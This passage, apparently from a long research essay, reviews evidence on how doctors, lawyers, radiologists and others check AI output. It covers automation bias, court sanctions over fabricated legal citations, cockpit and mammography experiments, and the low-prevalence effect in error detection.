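The vaccination error is the most like a bad citation, because a doctor who didn't already know the current guidance would have had to look it up. Doctors could catch the ketoacidosis error without looking anything up, because the symptoms were in the patient's message, yet only five flagged it. Putting the source next to the draft makes comparison easier, but the reviewer still has to compare them and understand what the source means.

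Twenty doctors is a small group, and no real patient could come to harm. All twenty worked from AI drafts, so we can't tell how many would have made the same mistakes writing their own replies.

Doctors also seem to treat AI drafts differently in real clinics. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, including several live pilots in which clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit those they did use. That is much better than sending 35–45% of faulty drafts untouched, perhaps partly because a doctor in a clinic can ignore a draft and write her own reply. However, the researchers commonly measured message length and how much of the text clinicians changed, neither of which shows how many errors the clinicians caught.

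### Trials with law students

Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota has worked on randomised trials of AI in legal work with several groups of colleagues. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first, in which GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) then tested two newer tools with 127 law students. The tools were o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, a legal research tool that uses retrieval-augmented generation. Each student did two assignments without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), a University of Michigan law school magazine.

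LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports 11 hallucinations in the students' work with o1-preview and 3 with Vincent. If every student finished every assignment, that is about one per 23 assignments with o1-preview and one per 85 with Vincent. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* adds that the rate with Vincent was roughly the same as without AI.

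These errors remained after whatever checking the students did. The researchers didn't count the errors in the AI's original answers, so we can't tell how many the students caught. With eleven errors left, o1-preview may have made hardly any mistakes, or it may have made many and the students caught most of them.

Both tools improved the students' work on four of the six assignments, mostly by making it clearer, better organised and more professional. The evidence that they made it more accurate was mixed. A supervisor who reviews by general impression could therefore mistake a better-written document for a more accurate one.

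The trial also provides some of the timings missing from the argument about Yuvaraj's verification-value paradox. Students finished five of the six assignments faster with AI, taking 12–28% less time with o1-preview and 14–37% less with Vincent. These figures include the time students spent checking, so they count against the paradox, but nobody made the students check to the standard a court requires.

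Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026), in *Law or Flaw*, tested whether an AI summary can replace the case itself. They randomly assigned criminal justice undergraduates to read either an excerpt from a real decision or an AI-generated summary of it, and asked both groups the same questions. Students with the summary could not answer correctly or fully, because it left out nuances of the decision. The researchers describe this as human review of AI material, but these students had no original to compare the summary with, so the study tested comprehension. The result still matters for citation checking, because a lawyer who relies on an AI summary to find out whether a case supports her argument may miss the passage that shows it doesn't.

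None of these trials measured how practising lawyers check AI work. A later trial, which Schwarcz discusses in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, also used law students. A 2025 comparison by the testing company Vals AI, described in LLRX, did include lawyers, who scored 69% on legal research questions, against 78–81% for the AI tools. But the lawyers served as a baseline and did not review the tools' answers. Students may be less careful than lawyers because they have no client or licence to lose, or more careful because they know somebody will grade their work.

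### What lawyers told the courts

Court records describe practising lawyers' real work, but only when something has gone wrong. One of the clearest accounts is *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, which Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. of the federal court in western Louisiana decided in May 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, quotes from his order.

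The plaintiff's lawyer, Wilkins, used Anthropic's Claude to write a brief. A law clerk reviewed it at his request and found that some of the quotations were false. Wilkins asked Claude to correct them, then filed the new version without reading it. It contained more false quotations. Edwards found seven that either did not appear in the decisions or misrepresented them, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). He fined Wilkins $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice.

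The clerk's review worked, but it covered only the first draft. After Claude rewrote the quotations, somebody needed to compare the new ones with the decisions. Wilkins seems to have treated the clerk's findings as a list of errors to correct, when they were also good evidence that he couldn't rely on Claude for quotations. He has promised that "a human with a law degree" will check every citation and quotation before he files, but that would fix the problem only if the check comes after the last change to the text.

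He must have known about the risk, since his own clerk had just shown it to him. Other lawyers say they didn't know. *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case* (Mississippi Free Press, 2026) reports that Kathleen Wilson, who used AI to draft a filing in late 2025, testified that she did not know it could invent sources. Two other lawyers in the same case admitted signing legal memoranda without checking the sources.

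*Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, in the federal court in Manhattan, shows why a lawyer's description of her own checking is weak evidence. Tricia Lindsay had filed two briefs with numerous non-existent cases. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein ordered her to explain in detail how she had drafted them, and she described her "typical" process of manually comparing case names, docket numbers and reporter citations with the primary sources and confirming that each authority supported her argument. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* reproduces much of his decision.

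This is close to a complete citation check, but Gorenstein found that it could not have taken place, because looking up any of the fabricated citations would have shown instantly that it was fake or inaccurate. Lindsay blamed typing errors, secondary sources and the search functions of legal databases. She denied that any computer system had played a substantive part beyond standard research and word-processing software, but later suggested that LexisNexis's AI features might have produced the citations. Gorenstein concluded that she had used an AI program and not checked its citations, and he fined her $2,500. Two months after his first order, she had filed a brief in the federal appeals court with two more fabricated citations.

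Lindsay evidently knew what a proper check involves, or could at least describe one. People answering surveys can also report the process they think they should follow rather than the one they follow. Lee and colleagues' participants had less reason to exaggerate because they had no judge to satisfy, but nobody compared their answers with what they had done.

The penalty also depends partly on how candid the lawyer is. Edwards commended Wilkins for his candour and treated it as a mitigating factor, while Gorenstein counted Lindsay's evasions as evidence of bad faith. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, fined a lawyer $2,500 for failing to verify an AI-drafted reply brief and for not being forthcoming about it. A lawyer caught with fake citations now has good reason to say she checked nothing, even if she did check some.

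Successful checks leave no trace in court decisions, so we can't use them to estimate how common any of these practices are. If nineteen lawyers in twenty looked up every citation, the decisions would be about the twentieth, and they would read much the same as if hardly anyone looked anything up. We also can't rank bad methods by how often they appear in the decisions, because we don't know how many lawyers use each method without getting caught.

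Comparisons between countries or tools have the same weakness. The Straits Times reports that 1,116 of the 1,600 examples then in Charlotin's database came from the United States, but this may reflect where people look for such cases as much as where they occur. It also reports that the data suggest specialised legal tools are more reliable than general chatbots. That may be true, but the difference may also reflect how many filings lawyers use each kind of tool for.

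### Substitutes for verification

Court records are better evidence of how checks fail than of how often they fail. The same few shortcuts appear in both the court cases and the research, and each leaves the reviewer feeling that some checking has taken place.

| What the reviewer does | Example | Errors that can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Judges whether the text is plausible | LoDuca read the *Mata* response for flow and grammar | Anything that reads well |
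| Asks the AI to confirm or correct | Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real; Wilkins asked Claude to fix its quotations | Errors that the model repeats, and new ones |
| Checks a sample | Schwartz confirmed two of his cases on Fastcase | Any error outside the sample |
| Checks existence but not content | Survey participants made sure that a source was real and reputable | Altered quotations, wrong pinpoints and misrepresented content |
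| Trusts where the citation supposedly came from | A Louisiana lawyer assumed that Westlaw had produced it | Any error, if the assumption is wrong |

Judging plausibility is the easiest of these to mistake for checking, because it involves reading the whole document. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI (2023)* reviews research on how people judge their own thinking. People tend to be more confident in information that is easy to process, and that confidence can lead them to think about it less. They also settle for less certainty when a problem takes longer to solve. Both tendencies are bad for citation checking, since AI text is usually fluent and the most important step, reading the source, is the slowest.

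A careful reader can sometimes catch a fake this way, as Castel did with *Varghese*, but he had the text of the supposed opinion, not just a citation. As Charlotin told The Straits Times, no lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to know that a case exists is to check.

Asking the AI to confirm a citation also fails if the model has no access to the decision, because it answers from the same training that produced the citation. Correcting a quotation is harder still, because the model needs the exact words of the opinion and without them can only write another plausible sentence. One of Lee and colleagues' participants had a similar experience with code, when the AI kept recommending the same wrong solution after he asked for a different one. Some participants compared one AI tool's answer with another's. A disagreement is a useful warning, but two models can agree on something false.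 A tool that finds and displays the opinion is much more useful, provided the lawyer reads it.

Sampling is a reasonable way to estimate how bad a draft is but a poor way to clear it for filing. If two of a brief's 30 citations are fabricated and the lawyer looks up five at random, there is a 69% chance that she finds neither. Even if she looks up 15, there is a 24% chance that she misses both. If she does find one, it is sensible to check all the others, since a draft with one invented case is more likely to contain another. Wilkins's clerk had given him that kind of warning.

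Lawyers sometimes trust a citation because of where they think it came from. In a case from the Eastern District of Louisiana, a lawyer told the court that Westlaw had generated her fabricated citations, but under oath she said that she had "assumed" so. Another lawyer had emailed them to her. Lindsay's appeal to "established legal research platforms" was a similar defence. Even citations that did come from Westlaw would have needed checking, because Westlaw's own AI tool often gave false answers in Magesh and colleagues' tests.

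Checking only that a source exists is the most defensible shortcut, because it is quick and catches the errors that embarrass lawyers most. It would not have helped Wilkins, whose problem was the quotations. But courts often treat invented cases more severely than misread ones, which gives lawyers a reason to check nothing more. When Gorenstein counted Lindsay's fabricated citations, he left out real cases on the right topic whose holdings she had completely mischaracterised, although he called such citations "grossly misleading" and said they might deserve sanctions too.

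## How a machine's answer biases the person reviewing it

Automation bias affects both whether people look at the evidence and what they notice when they do. It may explain why most of the doctors in Biro's experiment missed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis. Many of the lawyers who filed false citations never opened the source, but that can't explain the doctors' mistake, because the symptoms were in the message they were answering.

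The bias probably develops in steps. The reviewer sees the machine's answer before she has formed her own view, so it becomes the hypothesis she tests. She looks mainly for evidence that fits it, gives less attention to everything else, and feels justified in stopping once she finds a match.

The altered passage about *Fletcher v. District of Columbia* shows how this could happen with a citation. The passage names the wrong law as the one under which members of the Parole Commission acted. A lawyer who reads the passage first will look in *Fletcher* for the Parole Commission and section 1983 and find both. She may never compare the name of the other law, because the rest matches and she has already opened the case. She would be more likely to notice the difference if she read the opinion first and wrote down what it held. This is only an illustration, since most experiments on automation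 bias come from aviation and medicine.

### The cockpit studies

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published an experiment in which pilots experienced with computerised cockpits flew scenarios where they could make omission and commission errors. The researchers attributed these errors to automation bias.

Skitka's *Automation*, her final report on a research agreement with NASA, gives error rates from a simpler task. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave the wrong instruction on another six.

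Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or map on the same screen contradicted those instructions.

Even so, students who used the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others. An employer who looked only at the total would correctly conclude that the aid helped, but could overlook that its users were much worse at catching the events it missed. The same could happen in a law firm if an AI tool reduced the total number of citation errors but made lawyers less likely to catch the remaining ones.

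On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. People can therefore rely on a machine too much while underestimating its accuracy. But students who thought the aid made them more accurate, or felt that it took over responsibility for the monitoring, made more errors of both kinds.

A follow-up with 144 students tested some remedies. Adding a second person to watch the screen made no difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction. Students who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the normal training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

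Skitka also wanted to know whether people followed wrong instructions because they didn't check the other instruments, or because they checked them and sided with the machine anyway. To find out, she gave 70 students a written scenario in which they were flying a plane, heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer recommended shutting down engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students chose an engine 18 times, with different information about how reliable each source was and how far the nearest airport was.

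Skitka scored each choice as +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so there was no overall bias towards the computer. Students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. In a similar scenario about an overheating car, with 69 other students, the average was −0.01. Skitka concluded that people in the earlier experiments had probably not checked the gauges, since the students showed no preference for the computer when they knew what both sources indicated.

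That conclusion seems right for the cockpit task, but much of the difficulty was missing from the written scenarios, where students read in plain words that the gauges contradicted the computer. A reviewer usually has to discover the contradiction herself while doing other things.

### Where the attention goes

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. People shift their attention away from whatever the machine is handling, particularly when they have other tasks to attend to. They may not look at evidence that contradicts the machine, or they may look at it without fully taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found these effects in experts as well as novices.

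On this account, Biro's doctors could have read the child's symptoms and still sent the draft. It already contained a diagnosis, so they may have read the message without trying to diagnose the child themselves.

An eye-tracking study of breast screening provides more direct evidence. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026), describes how ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers caught a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. With the prompts, they also looked at these cases less often and for less time, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

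These were omission errors. The readers seem to have searched less when the AI marked nothing, even though it hadn't directed them to anything false. This supports the idea that a machine's output narrows the search, but there were only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately included far more AI errors than a clinic would see.

### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested commission errors with 27 radiologists and a pretend AI system. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and the system suggested a category for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

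| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups scored almost the same, so an employer who tested them only on those cases would see little benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones but got more than half of the ratings wrong.

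Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so we don't know how well the radiologists would have done alone, and we can't tell from these figures how much harm the wrong advice did. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% correctly without help, then correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have scored lower than 60%, the correct suggestions helped more than that and the wrong ones did less harm.

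Sánchez adds that a system in clinical use would be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient depended on these ratings. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a screening programme.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), both with and without AI. On scans where the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without the AI but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63.3% of readings either way. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the lack of change among very experienced readers could partly be chance.

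The type of task may also explain why the experts resisted bad advice about aneurysms better than bad advice about mammograms. The AI's false findings included harmless variations in the shape of blood vessels, which an expert may recognise at once. The right BI-RADS category for a mammogram can be less obvious, so a wrong suggestion can more easily change the expert's decision.

### Trained doctors and "cognitive surrender"

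Knowing about AI's weaknesses doesn't seem to be enough to protect reviewers from this bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional access to recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

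Three doctors who didn't know which group each participant was in scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Participating doctors who saw the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who saw unaltered ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors who saw faulty recommendations also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

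These averages include the three cases with no planted error. If the two groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted difference in the other three was about 23 points in the overall score and 29 points in choosing the right diagnosis. The trial had no group working without AI, so part of this difference may come from losing good advice rather than from believing bad advice.

All of the doctors in the trial had taken the course, so we can't tell how untrained doctors would have done, and the course may still have helped. A later trial tested a different kind of help, prompts designed to make doctors more careful.

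Qazi and colleagues let doctors decide whether to consult the AI, which is closer to ordinary work than showing them a suggestion with every case. A doctor could therefore have reasoned through a case alone and then changed her mind, or asked the AI first and reasoned very little.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, use the term "cognitive surrender" for leaving the thinking entirely to the AI. In one of their experiments, described in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, participants received cash for correct answers and feedback after each item. Shaw said both practices reduced deference to faulty AI but neither eliminated it.

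Pay gives people a reason to think for themselves, and feedback lets them discover that the AI is sometimes wrong. Lawyers already have a reason to think for themselves, but they rarely get comparable feedback. If nobody discovers a misapplied citation, the lawyer who filed it has no reason to become more careful.

### When people don't defer

Other research suggests that people don't accept everything an AI tells them. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. Each description came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and some of the estimates were deliberately wrong.

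Trainees in their first three years recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For fourth- and fifth-year trainees, all of whom had completed a rotation in breast imaging, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. The senior trainees also recognised wrong estimates, giving them a median confidence rating of one out of five, compared with five for right ones. The junior trainees' median rating was four for right estimates and only fell to three for wrong ones.

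The senior trainees deferred to the AI selectively. The wrong estimates may have been easy to spot, because they differed from the correct versions by at least 33 percentage points, and each group had only ten trainees. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer who knows the subject can use the AI's answer without automatically accepting it.

The largest trial found no sign that doctors copied the AI, though it wasn't a strong test of automation bias. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients and writes a report with preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests for the specialist they are about to see. The trial involved 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China, and randomly assigned which patients used the chatbot.

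If the doctors had copied the reports, their clinical notes for these patients should have differed from their notes for other patients. Tao and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell the two sets of notes apart, and it did little better than chance (F1 score 0.57, p = 0.81). They also compared the two sets separately on history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment, and found no significant differences.

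This is reassuring evidence against wholesale copying, but the hospitals had made copying difficult by showing the reports on the patient's phone. Doctors spent an average of 15 seconds on each report. More importantly, the researchers planted no errors. If the chatbot suggested the diagnosis a doctor would have reached anyway, her notes would look the same whether she had reasoned independently or accepted the suggestion.

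The doctors' diagnoses agreed with those of the chatbot, PreA, in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in fewer than 6%. The rest of the notes had no diagnosis to compare, so more than nine in ten of the recorded diagnoses agreed with PreA's. This doesn't show whether PreA influenced the doctors. Both may have been right, or some doctors may have followed it. Of the 72 doctors who found PreA useful for decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features, so at least some of them paid attention to those suggestions.

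People also reject good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If the doctors had copied good GPT-4 answers, they would probably have scored much higher. Goh and colleagues suggested that some doctors dismissed correct answers that conflicted with their first impression, or wrote poor prompts, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

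*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls this rejection of machine advice algorithmic aversion and treats it as the opposite of automation bias. A reviewer can have both biases, accepting a wrong answer on an unfamiliar subject and rejecting a right one that contradicts her opinion. Making reviewers more suspicious of AI in general could therefore reduce the first kind of mistake but increase the second.

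### Anchoring, trust and saved effort

There are three common explanations for why people follow a wrong answer. The first is anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls her own judgement towards it, even if she thinks the matter through. The second is trust, in which she expects the machine to be right. The third is that she wants to avoid the work of checking. More than one of these can apply at once, but they lead to different predictions.

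| Explanation | What an experiment should vary | When there should be more bias |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Whether people see the AI's answer before or after giving their own | When they see it first |
| Trust | Who supposedly gave the advice, or how accurate it has been | When people think well of the source |
| Saved effort | How hard the answer is to check, or the reward for being right | When checking is hard or the reward is small |

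The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because the suggestion was there from the start, it came from a system that had just been right ten times, and accepting it was easier than working out a rating. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that his team planned to use eye tracking to learn more about how radiologists make decisions with AI. Eye tracking could show whether radiologists examine an image less when they have a suggestion, which accuracy scores alone can't show.

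An experiment by Alan Wagner, Colin Holbrook and colleagues provides better evidence for trust. As Scientific American describes it, participants sorted images into civilians and enemy combatants and decided whether to fire a missile at each one. A robot then gave random feedback on each classification. Participants' first answers were mostly right, but they usually reversed them when the robot disagreed.

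The participants had already given an answer, so the robot couldn't have anchored their first judgement, and changing their answer didn't save them any work. Trust in the robot, or doubt about their own judgement, better explains why they changed it. This also suggests that having reviewers decide first won't always protect them, because they may abandon their decision when the machine disagrees.

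It is less clear whether people trust machines more than they trust other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. Much of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to take advice. But Scientific American reports another experiment, in which people classified images with guidance that was right only half the time. People with favourable attitudes to AI did worse than sceptics when they thought the guidance came from AI, but not when they thought it came from humans. Both results could be true if some people over-trust AI, others under-trust it, and the two effects roughly cancel out on average.

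The best evidence that people overrely on AI to save effort comes from the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. People overrelied more when checking was harder and less when they were paid more. Neither anchoring nor trust would obviously explain the effect of pay. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, pay and feedback also reduced deference, but some remained, which suggests that saving effort is only part of the explanation.

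*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they revised their first assessment after seeing an AI's output. Changes to the BI-RADS rating were split fairly evenly among cases where the AI had pointed out something the trainee had overlooked, cases where the trainee trusted the AI more than their own judgement, and cases with other or unclear reasons. When trainees changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI.

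A reviewer who changes a rating because the AI has pointed out a real abnormality is using the AI as intended, not showing bias. An experiment that counts only how often people switch to the machine's answer mixes useful corrections with blind acceptance, so researchers also need to record whether the machine was right. People don't always know why they changed their minds, so their stated reasons are weaker evidence than an experiment that varies the order, the source or the effort.

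### What applies to citations

We can learn very little about fabricated citations from mammography accuracy figures. Unlike a radiologist reading a scan, who can't look up whether the patient has cancer, a lawyer can look up whether a case exists. The AI's answer doesn't change the search result, so automation bias shouldn't have much effect if the lawyer does the search and the database is complete.

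The cockpit studies are more relevant to whether a lawyer does the search at all. The students in Skitka's study followed wrong instructions even though the correct information was on the same screen. A lawyer has to leave the draft and open a database, so she has more reason to skip the check.

A search can also fail to correct the bias if its result is ambiguous. Schwartz already believed that *Varghese* existed, so when he couldn't find it, he assumed there was another explanation. In Skitka's written scenarios, by contrast, students knew exactly what the gauges showed and how reliable they were. A search result that clearly showed a different case at the cited volume and page would have been harder to explain away.

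Checking a misapplied citation is much more like reading a mammogram. The lawyer has the opinion in front of her, but she must interpret it after seeing the AI's interpretation. Opening every source would not remove this problem. Expertise should help, as it did for the senior trainees and the aneurysm readers, though probably less when the AI cites an obscure case.

In Beck and colleagues' greenhouse gas experiment, people were worst at catching errors that required interpretation. This isn't proof of automation bias, because no participant worked without a suggested figure. The rules may simply have been hard to apply.

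The size of the effect is also uncertain because the experiments included so many errors. Dratsch's system was wrong in 30% of the later cases, and half of the recommendations given to one of Qazi's groups contained planted errors. Reviewers of legal citations may see far fewer mistakes, which could make them less watchful.

Researchers could test for anchoring directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would give lawyers real court opinions and AI-written claims about them, some of them wrong. Half of the lawyers would see the claim first, as they do now, and the other half would read the opinion and write down the relevant holding before seeing the claim. Both groups would have the same amount of time. If the lawyers who read the opinion first caught more of the wrong claims, anchoring would be a likely cause of the missed errors. If both groups missed the same number, the difficulty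 of the opinions or trust in the AI would be a more plausible cause, and changing the order would help little.

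## Whether rare errors are missed more often

People probably miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, but most of the evidence comes from studies of people searching images, not checking citations. At the lowest fabrication rate that Liu and colleagues measured, 1.23%, a lawyer would look up about 80 citations for each invented one she found.

A professional who rarely finds a false citation could become worse at catching the next one in two ways. She may monitor the tool less because it has seemed reliable so far, which psychologists call complacency. Or she may keep checking but become more willing to accept a citation. Psychologists have found that people searching images miss more targets when targets are rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect.

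### Complacency

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the aircraft for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The system caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low, for some participants, and a share that switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

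After about 20 minutes, people using a system with constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people using one whose reliability changed. This comparison doesn't show that people watch a more accurate system less closely. People may relax whenever a system behaves the same way for long enough, even if it is mediocre.

People caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, no matter how reliable the system was. A lawyer who sets aside an hour just to look up citations may therefore be less prone to complacency than one who checks them while revising the argument.

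In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) studied three possible influences besides reliability: the complexity of the monitoring, people's trust in the system and their experience with it. Experience may not help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

In *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less*, Rowe (2026) argues that checking can teach people to trust AI. As models improve, most checks find nothing wrong and the remaining errors are the ones students can't recognise, so students conclude that the tool is reliable. Rowe offers no data, but the argument is plausible for students who check only whether an answer looks right. A student who compares each claim with its source would find more of the errors. If she still found very few, she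 would be right to trust the tool more.

### The low-prevalence effect

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, a bit like an airport X-ray. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. At the lowest rate, they also decided much faster that an image had no tool. The 30% figure is based on only 20 tools per person, spread over 2,000 images.

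The effect also occurs in more realistic tasks. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) lists experiments with luggage, mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards.

Even rarer targets may be missed even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a phone game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had hardly ever seen the rarest items, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the gap.

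Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, said that players seemed to respond to how often each item appeared. If citation reviewers do the same, a lawyer who often finds wrong page numbers may still often miss altered quotations, because she rarely sees them.

### Failing to recognise an error or letting it pass

Psychologists use signal detection theory to work out whether a reviewer has become worse at telling true from false or has only become readier to say "fine". Suppose that she forms a level of suspicion about each citation. False citations are more suspicious on average, but some real ones look odd and some false ones look perfectly normal. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. Her criterion, c, is the level of suspicion at which she objects, measured from the midpoint between the averages. The formulas are

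d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the share of false citations she objects to, F is the share of real ones she objects to, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. If d′ falls, she has become worse at telling the two apart. If d′ stays the same and c rises, she can tell them apart as well as before but needs stronger evidence before she objects.

In an experiment by Fleck and Mitroff, reported in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), ten people looked for a tool among 3 to 18 objects on a screen.

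| Screens with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.74 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.73 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.73 | 1.37 |

The share of missed tools tripled, but sensitivity (d′) hardly changed. People also raised fewer false alarms, as we would expect if they had become more reluctant to say "tool". The last two columns are rough calculations from group averages. Each row includes only about four to seven false alarms, so the close match in d′ is partly luck.

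*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a much larger body of evidence, combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, changed by only 0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices.

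The true shift may be smaller than 1.80. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had enough data to include. But Caruso and colleagues think unpublished results are unlikely to overturn the finding.

Some of this shift is sensible, because when false citations are rare, a larger share of alarms will be false. To minimise her expected loss, a reviewer should object when

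P(evidence | false) / P(evidence | true) > (1 − p)/p × a/L

where p is the share of citations that are false, a is the cost of an unnecessary objection and L is the loss from letting a false citation through. The left side is how much more often she would see this evidence with a false citation than with a real one.

Suppose that objecting only requires a $10 lookup, and a missed fake costs $5,000. The threshold is 0.018 if 10% of citations are false and 0.198 if 1% are, so she needs evidence 11 times as strong at the lower rate. But she should still look up a citation whose appearance is nearly five times as typical of real citations as of false ones. A reviewer who relaxes because fakes are rare can easily forget that a lookup costs far less than a missed fake.

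### Fewer errors, but each more likely to survive

If we apply the miss rates from Wolfe and colleagues' experiment to 1,000 citations, a more accurate AI tool still leaves fewer errors in total. The other rows show what happens if checking stops or the number of citations rises.

| Situation | False citations | Share missed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool, 10% false | 100 of 1,000 | 16% | 16 |
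| Better tool, 1% false | 10 of 1,000 | 30% | 3 |
| Better tool, nobody checks | 10 of 1,000 | 100% | 10 |
| Slightly better tool, 5% false, nobody checks | 50 of 1,000 | 100% | 50 |
| Better tool, six times as many citations | 60 of 6,000 | 30% | 18 |

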